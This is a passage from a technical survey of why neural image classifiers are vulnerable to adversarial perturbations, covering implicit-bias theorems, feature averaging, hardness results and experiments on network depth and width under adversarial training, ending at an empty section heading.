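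Requiring outputs to be exactly zero causes most of the fragility in this example. A classifier only has to give the right label the highest score. Suppose the score for label *i* is $x_i\cdot x$, where $x_i$ is the point with that label. At $x_i$, its lead over any other score is about *d*, and the gradient of that lead has a length of about √(2*d*). The distance to the boundary is therefore about √(*d*/2), the same half-distance that the nearest-point classifier achieves. The example shows that fitting particular output values can make a network fragile, but not that accurate linear networks must be fragile.

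Gao and colleagues also give an argument for non-linear networks. Let *g* be the lead of the right score over a rival, and let *θ* be the angle between the gradient of *g* and the straight line to the nearest example of the rival class. Moving along that line changes *g* at a rate proportional to cos *θ*, while an attacker who follows the gradient gets the full rate. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, then

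$$\frac{\text{length of the attack}}{\text{distance to the other class}} \approx \cos\theta.$$

In many dimensions most directions are nearly perpendicular, so cos *θ* is small unless training aligns the gradient with the difference between the classes.

Results from small experiments match the formula. On an artificial task with 17 inputs, ReLU networks changed their answers after perturbations of about 0.15 times the relevant distance, and the measured cosines were also about 0.15. With 12 inputs, networks with one hidden layer were about a third as robust as the nearest-point classifier over short distances. Gao and colleagues report similarly small ratios for networks with more layers.

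This is harder to apply to photographs, because classifying a photograph by its nearest training picture is not very accurate. A network may be right to ignore part of the difference between a cat picture and the nearest dog picture, since much of that difference is background. The formula also describes a fragile network without explaining why training leaves the gradient poorly aligned.

Gao and colleagues use their examples to dispute the idea that non-robust features should be removed from the data. In their view, a non-robust feature may be a small part of a robust one, and a robust classifier would need it along with the other parts.

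### How widely a class spreads

Salvatore and colleagues asked what else a network accepts as a cat, apart from cats. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class *c* as the set of all possible pictures that the network assigns to the class with high confidence:

$$\left\{x\in[0,1]^{D} : p(c\mid x) > 0.9\right\},$$

where *D* is the number of colour values and *p*(*c* | *x*) is the network's probability for class *c*. To sample this set, they start from a picture of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability until it passes 0.9.

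They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their *j*th principal direction, the participation ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The variance-based measure is a ratio that equals 10 when samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. It gave about 10 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, but it gives about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the perceptual manifolds of an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy. The nearest-neighbour measure gave about 20 for the photographs and gives at least 500 for the network's manifolds.

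The pattern also holds for larger pictures and for models without fixed labels. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, while photographs of one class had a ratio of about 20. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, exceeded 135,000 both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues propose that this causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, then every picture of a dog or an aeroplane should be close to it. If they are right, more robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, they found a clear negative correlation between the dimension and robust accuracy. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still 25 times that of photographs. As expected, samples also moved farther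 from their starting noise when the dimension was lower.

Samples from ordinary networks look like noise. But for a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples from its lowest-dimensional classes are recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

### Whether high dimension causes fragility

The correlation does not establish that a lower dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training could reduce the dimension and improve robustness separately, and the study did not include an experiment that changed the dimension alone. The correlation is also imperfect, since one of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43% even though the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016.

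The confidence threshold may account for part of the correlation. Ordinary networks often give real photographs a probability of 95% or more, but robust networks give correctly classified ones only 60% to 70%. A threshold of 0.9 therefore selects typical inputs for an ordinary network and extreme ones for a robust network. That alone could make the robust network's set smaller and more distant. For CLIP, the threshold was a similarity of 0.6 between picture and caption. Photographs that match a vague caption reach only about 0.3, so the set leaves out the typical photographs it is supposed to represent.

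A high participation ratio also doesn't mean that a set is large. A ball of radius 0.001 around a single picture varies equally in every direction, so its ratio is 3,072, but it fills almost none of the space. Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has full dimension, because each confident input has a small ball of confident inputs around it. The ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, which depends partly on the sampling method. If the search needs to change the noise only slightly, the samples remain noise, and pure noise has a ratio close to 3,072. The ratio and the distance from noise therefore partly measure the same thing. The measurements do establish that, close to almost any random picture, there are inputs that ordinary networks accept as confident examples of any class.

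To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model in which the perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions and a random centre. The average squared distance from a random picture to it is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where *R* is the typical radius. As *d* rises from a few dimensions to 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. But the model assumes a large ellipsoid, with radii between 6 and 30, so size contributes to the result as well as dimension. And a squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, fourteen times the usual Euclidean budget. The model explains why high-dimensional sets can be closer, but not why they are as close as adversarial examples are.

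Explanations based on directions outside the data face a further problem. Salvatore and colleagues note that Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself, the surface on which real pictures lie. Leftover starting weights can't explain these examples, since training adjusts the weights along the directions in which pictures vary. The perceptual-manifold hypothesis allows for them, but its main measurements start from random noise, far from that surface. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement from photographs of other classes, and the distances were slightly shorter but ranked the networks in the same order. Noise is therefore a reasonable substitute for photographs as a starting point, but even a search that starts from a photograph could leave the surface of real pictures at the first step.

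## Which network training finds among those that fit

Many networks fit the same training data, some robust and others fragile. Gradient descent tends to reach some of these networks rather than others, a tendency called implicit bias. Researchers first studied this bias to explain why networks with more weights than training examples still do well on new data. They have since proved, mostly for networks with one hidden layer, that the same bias can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

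### A margin in the weights

A classifier with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, can assign them by the sign of its score *N*(*θ*, *x*). The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−*yN*)), which shrinks as the score moves further from zero on the correct side but never reaches zero. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no output bias, doubling every weight and bias multiplies all the scores by four and changes no label. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, training can always lower the loss by making the weights larger. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction (their sizes relative to one another) affects the labels.

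Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved where this direction ends up under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, build on their theorem. If gradient flow reaches a loss so low that every training example must be on the right side, the loss then tends to zero, and the direction of *θ* converges to a stationary point of the problem

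$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N(\theta,x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, known as the KKT conditions, but it may not be the minimum.

For a linear classifier *w*·*x*, the solution to this problem is also the most robust linear fit. An example's distance from the boundary is the size of its score divided by ‖*w*‖, so the smallest *w* that keeps every score at 1 or more puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. In a network with a hidden layer, small weights no longer guarantee that the boundary is far from the examples.

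### One hundred clusters

An original calculation, based on constructions from this literature, shows how much the two kinds of margin can differ. Suppose inputs have *d* = 10,000 values and fall into *k* = 100 very tight clusters. The cluster centres are perpendicular to one another and have length √*d* = 100. Half of the clusters are labelled +1 and half −1.

Perpendicular centres of length 100 are about 141 apart. Labelling each input by its nearest centre puts the boundary halfway between them, so an input at a centre keeps its label under any change shorter than about 71.

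Another rule adds up the centres of each class and checks which sum the input matches better. Its score is

$$\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\,\mu_j\cdot x,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster *j* and $y_j$ its label. The score is 1 at every positive centre and −1 at every negative one. An attacker who starts at a positive centre can move the input by 1 away from each positive centre's direction and by 1 towards each negative centre's. Each move lowers the score by only 0.01, but the 100 moves together bring it to 0. Since the moves are perpendicular, their combined length is √100 = 10, or √(*d*/*k*) in general.

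Both rules label unaltered inputs perfectly, but the second is about seven times easier to fool. ReLU networks with one hidden layer can behave like either rule. The table compares three such networks, each of which gives every centre a score with the correct sign and a magnitude of exactly 1. The third column shows the quantity that the weight-space problem minimises. Each unit's size can be divided between its incoming and outgoing weights without changing the function, and the column uses the division that makes this quantity smallest.

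| Hidden units | Bias of each unit | Sum of squared weights and biases | Change needed to flip the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per class, adding up its centres | 0 | 0.28 | 10 |
| One per cluster | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| One per cluster | −1 | 200 | 71 |

The bias of −1 makes the last network robust. It keeps each unit off until the input has moved 50 towards that unit's centre, so an attacker can't add up many small effects. A change of 50 can bring the score to zero, but making it negative takes 71. The biases also make the robust network about 700 times as large as the one that adds up the centres, by the measure on which gradient flow favours small networks.

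### Why training does not stop at the robust network

The KKT conditions rule the robust network out. Let unit *j* have incoming weights $w_j$, bias $b_j$ and outgoing weight $v_j$. At a stationary point,

$$w_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i y_i s_{ij}\,x_i, \qquad b_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i y_i s_{ij}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if unit *j* is on at example *i* and 0 if it is off. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is never negative, and is zero for any example whose score is beyond 1. The coefficients on the training inputs in $w_j$ must add up to the unit's bias. In the robust network, each unit's weights are 0.0002 times a single centre, so a stationary point would need a bias of 0.0002, but its bias is −1.

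Vardi and colleagues prove a much more general result. They take *m* training points of length √*d* that are nearly perpendicular, and assume that each class contains a fixed share of them. If the product $x_i\cdot x_l$ of two different points never exceeds *p* in size, the theorem allows

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

which is 3,333 points in the example above. A network with one unit per point can then label the points correctly and withstand changes of order √*d*. But at every stationary point, whatever the network's width, a single perturbation of order √(*d*/*m*) flips every training example. It points along the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and only its sign depends on the example.

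The proof first shows that every training example has a score of exactly 1. Moving a positive example against the perturbation's direction increases the input to every unit that lowers the score, and never increases the input to a unit that raises it. Some of the units that lower the score may be off at the start, but the conditions limit how far below zero their inputs can be. A short move therefore brings them all to the point of switching on, and a further short move lowers the score to −1.

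Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random points with random labels, using inputs with *d* values, where *d* ranged from 100 to 1,000, and up to *d*^1.5 points. When *d* is 1,000, that is about 31,600 points, far more than the theorem allows. Moving the inputs in a single direction, by a distance well below √*d*, still flipped the classification of every example whose score was within 10% of the smallest. This group included at least 92% of the training points. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. To get close to the theoretical limit, they trained until the loss fell below 10^(−30), much further than is normal for image classifiers.

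### Accurate on new examples and still fragile

The theorem covers training points, but robust accuracy is measured on new ones. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) covers new points for clustered data. The cluster centres are nearly perpendicular to one another and have length √*d*. Each example is a centre with normal noise, of standard deviation *σ* at most 1, added to every coordinate. The result requires at least *k* ln² *d* training examples, about 8,500 for the *k* and *d* used above, so that every cluster is represented.

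Under these conditions, every stationary point labels nearly all new examples correctly, but a single perturbation of order √(*d*/*k*) changes the labels of nearly all of them. A network with one unit per cluster also labels nearly all new examples correctly, and it withstands perturbations of up to √*d*/8. The result holds for any width, so the extra parameters that the law of robustness requires are not enough to make gradient flow converge to a robust network.

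The accuracy and the fragility both arise because each unit's weights are a combination of training inputs. Inputs from a new example's own cluster point in nearly the same direction as the example, and the other clusters contribute little, so the score has the right sign. But the combination also makes the score sensitive to changes along all *k* centres at once, even though an example belongs to only one cluster. Since the harmful direction depends only on the centres and their labels, it works against every network that gradient flow could reach. This fits the observation that adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

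These theorems are for very high-dimensional inputs. With *σ* = 1, the assumed limit on the number of clusters allows two only if the input dimension *d* exceeds one million. At *d* = 10,000, it allows 100 clusters only if they are extremely tight.

### Feature averaging

Gradient flow approaches a stationary point very slowly, so these proofs don't show what a network looks like after a realistic amount of training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed ordinary gradient descent step by step on exactly perpendicular clusters. They kept the output weights fixed and started the other weights very small. After a finite number of steps, all the hidden units that raise the score have almost the same incoming weights, a multiple of the sum of the positive centres. The same is true of the units that lower the score, but with the negative centres. The network then behaves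 like the summing rule in the example, with nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy once the budget is of order √(*d*/*k*).

The theorem requires *d* to be at least of order *k*^10 and the number of training examples to be at least of order *k*^7. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would require at least ten billion input values and ten million examples. Li and colleagues chose these conditions to make the calculation manageable. They found the same averaging in a much smaller experiment, with ten clusters, 3,072 input values and 1,000 examples.

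If averaging is the problem, labels that distinguish the clusters should help, and Li and colleagues prove that they do. They train a network to predict each example's cluster, then add up the probabilities it assigns to the clusters in each class. Each unit aligns with a single cluster centre, and the two-class classifier withstands changes of order √*d*.

Finer labels alone don't guarantee a robust network. Li and colleagues construct another network that identifies the clusters almost perfectly but can still be fooled by perturbations of order √(*d*/*k*), because its score for each cluster also includes the centres of all the other clusters in the same class. Gradient descent happens to avoid this network, so its implicit bias helps robustness with *k* labels, although it harms robustness with two.

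To test this on photographs, Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network, and trained only the new part. When trained with two labels, the new units aligned about equally with the average features of all five classes in their group, whereas with ten labels each unit aligned mainly with one class. The team also trained whole ResNet-18 networks from scratch, on the merged CIFAR-10 classes and on odd versus even MNIST digits. Under projected gradient descent attacks, networks trained with ten labels distinguished the two groups more accurately than networks trained with two.

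The second experiment is better evidence about deep networks because it trained every layer. It shows that finer labels help, but not that averaging caused the difference. Ten labels are not enough for robustness, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already use ten and fail almost completely under standard attacks. One guess is that a class such as "dog" contains many clusters that its label does not distinguish.

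### A different activation function

Averaging also depends on the activation function. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a function they call the polynomial ReLU,

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

For inputs of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (*p* − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between *w* and *x*. When *p* = 1, it is the ordinary ReLU.

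The change matters early in training, when small starting weights change direction but hardly grow. Every training centre that switches on an ordinary ReLU unit pulls on it equally, so a unit that raises the score turns towards the average of the positive centres. With the polynomial version, a centre's pull is proportional to the cosine raised to the power *p* − 1. If a unit's cosine is 0.2 with one positive centre and 0.1 with another, then with *p* = 3 the first centre pulls four times as hard as the second, and the difference grows as the unit turns towards the first.

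A network with one such unit per cluster needs no biases. In the example with 100 clusters, the attack of length 10 changes each unit's normalised input by 0.01. That is enough to bring the score to zero if the network uses ordinary ReLU units that add up the centres of each class. With one unit per centre and *p* = 3, the correct unit's output falls from 1 to 0.99³ ≈ 0.97, while the 50 opposing units together contribute 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005.

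For centres of length 1, Min and Vidal prove that changes of size about 1/√*k* can fool the averaging classifier, while the classifier with one unit per centre withstands changes up to about √2/2. In the example, these sizes are 10 and 71. They conjecture that training leads to the first classifier when *p* = 1 and to the second when *p* is 3 or a little more. They support this with a partial proof for the early phase of training and with experiments on ten clusters. Li and colleagues later proved the *p* = 1 part, which covers ordinary ReLU networks, under their own conditions.

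Min and Vidal also trained networks with 500 hidden units on real data to tell odd digits from even ones. Higher values of *p* gave more robustness against a max-norm attack and slightly better clean accuracy. The units did not learn individual digits, though, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. The result still shows that changing the activation function can make a network more robust at the same depth.

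### Simple features, real photographs and deeper networks

The averaging network is simple in a definite sense: it needs only two units and small weights. That fits the preference for simple features proposed in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*. The theorem behind that proposal concerns networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1. Suppose a network of width $W_0$ can give every training example a score of at least $c_0$ on the right side. Suppose also that, once certain perturbed copies join the data, no network of this width can achieve an average above $c_1$. A wider network that minimises the ordinary loss then has a robust accuracy of at most 1 minus a quantity of order

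$$\frac{c_0-2c_1}{d\,W_0},$$

apart from correction terms. With thousands of input values, this guarantees only a tiny loss of robustness unless the scores are very large. The theorem also contains no measure of how simple a feature is, so the preference for simple features is an interpretation of the result. The cluster theorems support such a preference better, because they identify the particular classifier that training reaches.

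It is less clear how much of image classifiers' fragility comes from averaging, but a rough calculation suggests that averaging patterns of pixels cannot explain all of it. CIFAR-10's colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a picture is typically about 14 in Euclidean distance from the average colour. A space of 3,072 dimensions can hold at most 3,072 perpendicular centres. Even if a network averaged that many, the boundary would be about 14/√3,072 ≈ 0.25 away. But the ordinary network in Ilyas and colleagues' comparison was only 4.5% accurate against adversarial changes of up to 0.25, so the boundary was usually closer than that. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks combine features in more complex ways. In a deep network, the hidden layers could compute those features, and the features themselves may be easy to disturb.

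Depth is the main gap in the theory. The theorem about the weight-space margin applies to any homogeneous ReLU network, where multiplying all the parameters by a factor multiplies every score by a fixed power of that factor. Deep networks without biases meet this condition, but biases in later layers break it. The proofs that the resulting networks are fragile cover only one hidden layer. In the example, training favored the fragile network because the robust one's biases increased its parameter norm. Extra layers might allow a robust classifier with smaller weights, or they might allow a fragile one with even smaller weights. These theorems show that premise 4 can fail while the other three premises hold, but they don't show whether depth makes the failure better or worse.

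### Robust classifiers that are hard to learn

A different training method might avoid the bias of gradient descent, but only if some efficient method can find a robust network. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that, for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one with unlimited computing time. A program can try every candidate and keep one that is robust on the examples, but this can take exponentially long.

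Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task for which they prove that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn a robust classifier, even for small perturbations. Such an algorithm can obtain only approximate averages over the data, never single examples. The two classes in the task differ robustly along a hidden direction, but these averages reveal almost nothing about that direction. A separate fragile pattern also predicts the label, so a simple linear classifier is accurate until an attacker removes the pattern. Gradient descent works mostly with averages over the data too, so the result covers something close to ordinary training.

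In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) used cryptography to construct tasks that are hard for every efficient method. One way to build such a task is to set a single coordinate equal to the label. The other coordinates contain a random string *r* and one further bit, encoded with an error-correcting code so that both can be recovered after large perturbations. The further bit equals the label if *F*(*r*) = 0 and the opposite label if *F*(*r*) = 1, where *F* is a function that depends on a secret key.

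Anyone who knows the key can decode *r*, calculate *F*(*r*) and recover the label, even after an attack. A network can do the same with the key stored in its weights. A learner without the key must rely on the open coordinate, which an attacker can change. If *F* looks random to every efficient program, the learner can't use the remaining coordinates to do better than guessing. Such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. A robust network of moderate size therefore exists, but no efficient training method finds it, and extra layers don't help because they don't supply the key.

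Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. If an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but is hard to learn in this way, the task can be used to build cryptographic tools such as one-way functions. They call this a win-win result because either robust learning is feasible or the task provides a new cryptographic tool.

### Stable networks that a fixed design excludes

*The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves two theorems. Neither establishes that robust networks exist but no algorithm can compute them, though it is easy to merge the two into that claim.

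One result concerns networks whose depth and widths are fixed in advance. The data are points along a line with alternating labels, much like Telgarsky's, except that every second point also has a tiny value *δ* in another coordinate. A small network can label all the points using only that coordinate, but an attacker can set it to zero. The network must then fit the alternating labels along the line, and a ReLU network of fixed size has too few straight pieces to do so when the row is long enough. Every network of the chosen design is therefore inaccurate or unstable once there are enough data, although a larger network can be both accurate and stable.

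Bastounis and colleagues present this as a barrier for deep learning methods, including adversarial training. It limits what networks of a given size can represent, so it bears on premise 3 more than on premise 4. Depth even helps here, because the argument requires a longer row of points for a deeper network. The row must have about three times as many points as the product of the layer widths after adding one to each, which is roughly 100,000 for three hidden layers of 32 units and more than 10^15 for ten such layers. The stable network also resists only minute changes. Its guaranteed budget shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples, so for 10,000 examples it is about 10^(−16), ignoring constants, compared with about 0.004 for one colour level.

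The other theorem is about computability. For some training sets, a network exists that minimises a standard loss, but no algorithm can reliably calculate its outputs, even on the training points. Any algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can fail with a probability as close to 1/2 as one likes. The algorithm may read the training inputs to any finite number of digits. For the points just described, that isn't always enough to distinguish a tiny *δ* from zero, and a network of the chosen design fits a long enough row if *δ* is positive but not if it is zero. Bastounis and colleagues do not show that the networks in this theorem are stable, and a network that fits the points by relying on *δ* would be fragile.

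### Whether photographs are hard in this sense

All these hard tasks are artificial. Their designers hid the robust pattern behind a secret key, a hidden direction or a very long row of alternating labels, and added a fragile pattern that makes ordinary learning easy. Photographs also contain fragile patterns that predict the label, but there is no comparable evidence that their robust patterns are hidden from efficient learners.

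The partial success of adversarial training is evidence against the strongest form of hardness, seen in the cryptographic tasks, where no efficient learner can do better than guessing under attack. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored far above the 10% expected from guessing on new CIFAR-10 pictures under attack, and a stronger attack would probably not reduce its accuracy to that level. People also learn to recognise objects in altered photographs, although evolution may have supplied part of what they need, as a key would in the cryptographic tasks.

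A weaker form of hardness may still hold, in which efficient methods might find somewhat robust classifiers for photographs but not ones as robust as human vision. The theorems can't rule this out, because they concern particular constructed tasks, and the failure of known methods can't prove it. Ordinary training can fail even without such hardness. In the cluster tasks, a robust network is easy to write down, and gradient descent finds one when given finer labels.

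## What extra layers do when training demands robustness

The failure of deep networks under ordinary training does not settle whether extra layers help when networks are trained for robustness, as in adversarial training. Larger networks trained this way are usually more robust, but the effect depends heavily on whether the extra size is depth or width and where in the network it is added.

### The first enlarged networks

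Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with a loss that gave equal weight to unaltered digits and digits altered by the one-step attack. With 240 units per layer, the network still made errors on the altered training digits, so they widened it to 1,600 units per layer. The wider network's error on altered test digits was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. The extra units were useful only with the new loss. Under ordinary training, the wide network overfitted slightly, and its error on unaltered test digits was 1.14%, compared with 0.94% for the narrow one. With the new loss, the wide network's error on those digits fell to an average of 0.78%.

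These figures don't separate the effect of size from that of the loss, because they don't include the narrow network's adversarial error after adversarial training. The test also used the same one-step attack as the training, so 17.9% is probably too low. When the wide network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Mądry and colleagues gave the standard argument for why robustness should need a bigger network. A straight line may separate two sets of points but still cut through the small squares of allowed perturbations around some of them. The boundary then has to bend around those squares, which takes more capacity.

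They tested this on digits, starting with a small convolutional network with layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubling these sizes. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range. Ordinary training made even the small networks accurate, but training against projected gradient descent left them giving every digit the same label. An attack can't change a constant answer, so a network too small to be both accurate and stable can lower its worst-case loss at the expense of accuracy. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked digits fell.

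Their best digit network, with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units, kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran on it directly. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet with layers ten times the usual width was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel's colour values by up to eight levels.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) disputes the conclusion that capacity improves robustness. It reports that the entire first layer of the robust digit network only scales and thresholds the pixels, which leaves much of the network's capacity unused, and it argues that surplus capacity is a liability. This observation weakens the evidence from digits, because a threshold can remove most changes of 0.3 from images that are almost pure black and white, but not from photographs. But the observation doesn't explain why the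 smallest networks failed to learn at all.

Both of these early studies enlarged their networks by adding units or filters to existing layers. They are often cited as evidence that robustness needs bigger networks, which is fair, but they contain no evidence about depth.

### Up to 638 layers

The largest test of depth is in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, where Xie and Yuille trained ResNets with 152 to 638 layers on attacked ImageNet pictures. They tested each network with 2,000 gradient steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class, with a total change of at most 16 levels per pixel value. The table's last column, calculated for this report, divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy to estimate the share of correctly classified pictures that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

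| Layers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct pictures that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% | 68.0% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% | 69.0% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% | 68.2% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% | 69.3% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% | 69.5% |

Accuracy under attack rose with each increase in depth, by 4.5 points in total, but under ordinary training, clean accuracy improved little beyond about 200 layers. Xie and Yuille conclude that networks usually called deep are still shallow for adversarial training.

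Most of the improvement came from better recognition, though. If the surviving share had stayed at 68.0%, the deepest network would still have scored 45.7%, so better recognition accounts for 3.5 of the 4.5 points. Four times as many layers made the network noticeably better at classifying pictures but only slightly harder to fool on those it got right. The deeper networks also had more parameters, and there was no wider network of equal size, so we can't tell whether a 152-layer network with as many parameters would have done as well.

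Other choices mattered far more than depth. When Xie and Yuille trained the 152-layer network on a mixture of attacked and unaltered pictures, it scored 20.9%, compared with 39.2% when they left out the unaltered pictures. They traced the difference to batch normalisation, which was averaging over two very different kinds of picture. With a method that normalises each picture separately, the mixture gave 39.0%. Changing the normalisation method therefore added 18 points, four times the gain from 486 extra layers.

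The same experiment shows that weak attacks can give misleading results. When the attack ran for ten steps instead of 2,000, the network trained on the mixture scored 56.2% and the other scored 52.5%, so the ten-step attack alone would have ranked them in the wrong order.

### Where the layers go

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues varied depth much more finely. They started from WRN-34-10, a 34-layer residual network ten times the usual width and a standard choice for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It has three stages of five blocks, with two convolutional layers in each block. They trained networks with every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage, 125 in all, against a ten-step attack. They then tested each network against a 20-step attack with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

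The standard layout ranked 45th for robustness. The most robust layout had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It scored about 54% with 22 million parameters, roughly half the standard number. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than others with 20 million. When the researchers changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it.

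The winning network is deeper than the standard one, with 17 blocks instead of 15, and so four more layers. It still has fewer parameters because layers in the last stage have so many weights. A convolution there connects 640 channels to 640 and has about 3.7 million weights, compared with 0.23 million in the first stage, where there are 160 channels. The experiment is therefore evidence against parameters near the output, but not against depth.

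Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it. With 40% of its usual width, the network had 17 million parameters and scored 55.0%. Huang and colleagues then scaled this design up and down:

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 4.3 million | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 17.1 million | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 38.3 million | 87.7% | 55.3% |
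| 68.1 million | 88.1% | 55.4% |

Increasing the network's size sixteenfold from four million parameters raised the score by only 1.3 points. A network can also be too small, since removing the last stage lowered the score by about two points relative to the standard network.

Huang and colleagues propose a trade-off between capacity and steepness as an explanation. They prove that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights grows with width and exponentially with depth. Like the products of layer norms, this bound is of little use for judging a trained network. Their measurements of trained networks are more useful. Shrinking the last stage made the network's output change less under attack, while narrowing the first stage made that stage less steep but left the whole network about as steep as before.

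The redesigned network's advantage shrinks under a stronger test. It led a standard network of nearly equal size by 2.3 points under the 20-step attack, but by only 0.8 points (50.0% to 49.2%) under AutoAttack, the sequence of four attacks that *RobustBench* uses. Other researchers' repeated runs of similar networks varied by up to 0.8 points, so a single gap of that size could be due to chance. But the redesigned network also led by 0.6 to 1.6 points with three other methods of robust training, so the effect is probably real and small.

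Later design rules also balance depth and width instead of maximising either. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) combines a redesigned block with a rule for dividing computation between depth and width, and reports 63.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 when training includes 500,000 extra images. *Robust Principles* (2023) recommends a range for the ratio of width to depth, along with smooth activation functions.

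### Wider networks and stable predictions

Width also has a drawback, according to Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* They count a picture as robust if the network labels it correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes the label. They call the share of pictures that meet the second condition, whether or not the label is correct, perturbation stability. Zhu and colleagues use the same name for a different measure.

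Their training loss has two matching parts,

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) - L(\theta,x,y)\right],$$

where *λ* sets the weight of stability. With *λ* = 1 this is the adversarial training described earlier. They also used TRADES, a method that replaces the bracket with a penalty on any difference between the network's probabilities for a picture and for its altered version. The networks were 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, with widths of 1, 5 and 10 times the usual number of filters, and the attack took 20 steps at 8/255. The last column is again an original calculation.

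| Training | *λ* | Width | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Stability | Share of correct pictures that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 1 | 77.3% | 48.0% | 66.5% | 62.1% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 10 | 85.6% | 50.1% | 61.6% | 58.5% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 10 | 85.4% | 55.8% | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| TRADES | 6 | 1 | 76.3% | 47.8% | 69.3% | 62.7% |
| TRADES | 6 | 10 | 84.9% | 54.2% | 67.3% | 63.8% |
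| TRADES | 18 | 10 | 82.2% | 56.4% | 72.0% | 68.6% |

At a fixed *λ*, wider networks were more accurate but less stable. The best *λ* for TRADES rose with width, from 9 to 12 to 18. Researchers had been choosing *λ* on small networks and reusing it on large ones, which lowered the widest network's score by about two points.

The evidence that width makes networks easier to fool is weaker than the stability column suggests. Under TRADES at *λ* = 6, the narrow network mislabelled 23.7% of the pictures, and about nine tenths of those wrong labels were stable. That is unsurprising if the attack only tried to lower the score of the right label, since this would rarely change a label that was already wrong. A network that makes fewer mistakes would then score lower on stability for that reason alone. Among pictures that the networks classified correctly, the wide TRADES network resisted the attack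 slightly better than the narrow one. Under plain adversarial training, the wide network was worse on this measure until a larger *λ* more than made up the difference.

Wu and colleagues support their account with a theorem. For a ReLU network with *H* layers of width *m*, the length of the loss gradient near an input is at most of order √(*mH*), so this bound grows with both depth and width. Like Zhu and colleagues' bound, it is only an upper limit and assumes lazy training. Wu and colleagues also measured gradients during training and found that they were generally larger in wider networks.

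### Early layers have to change

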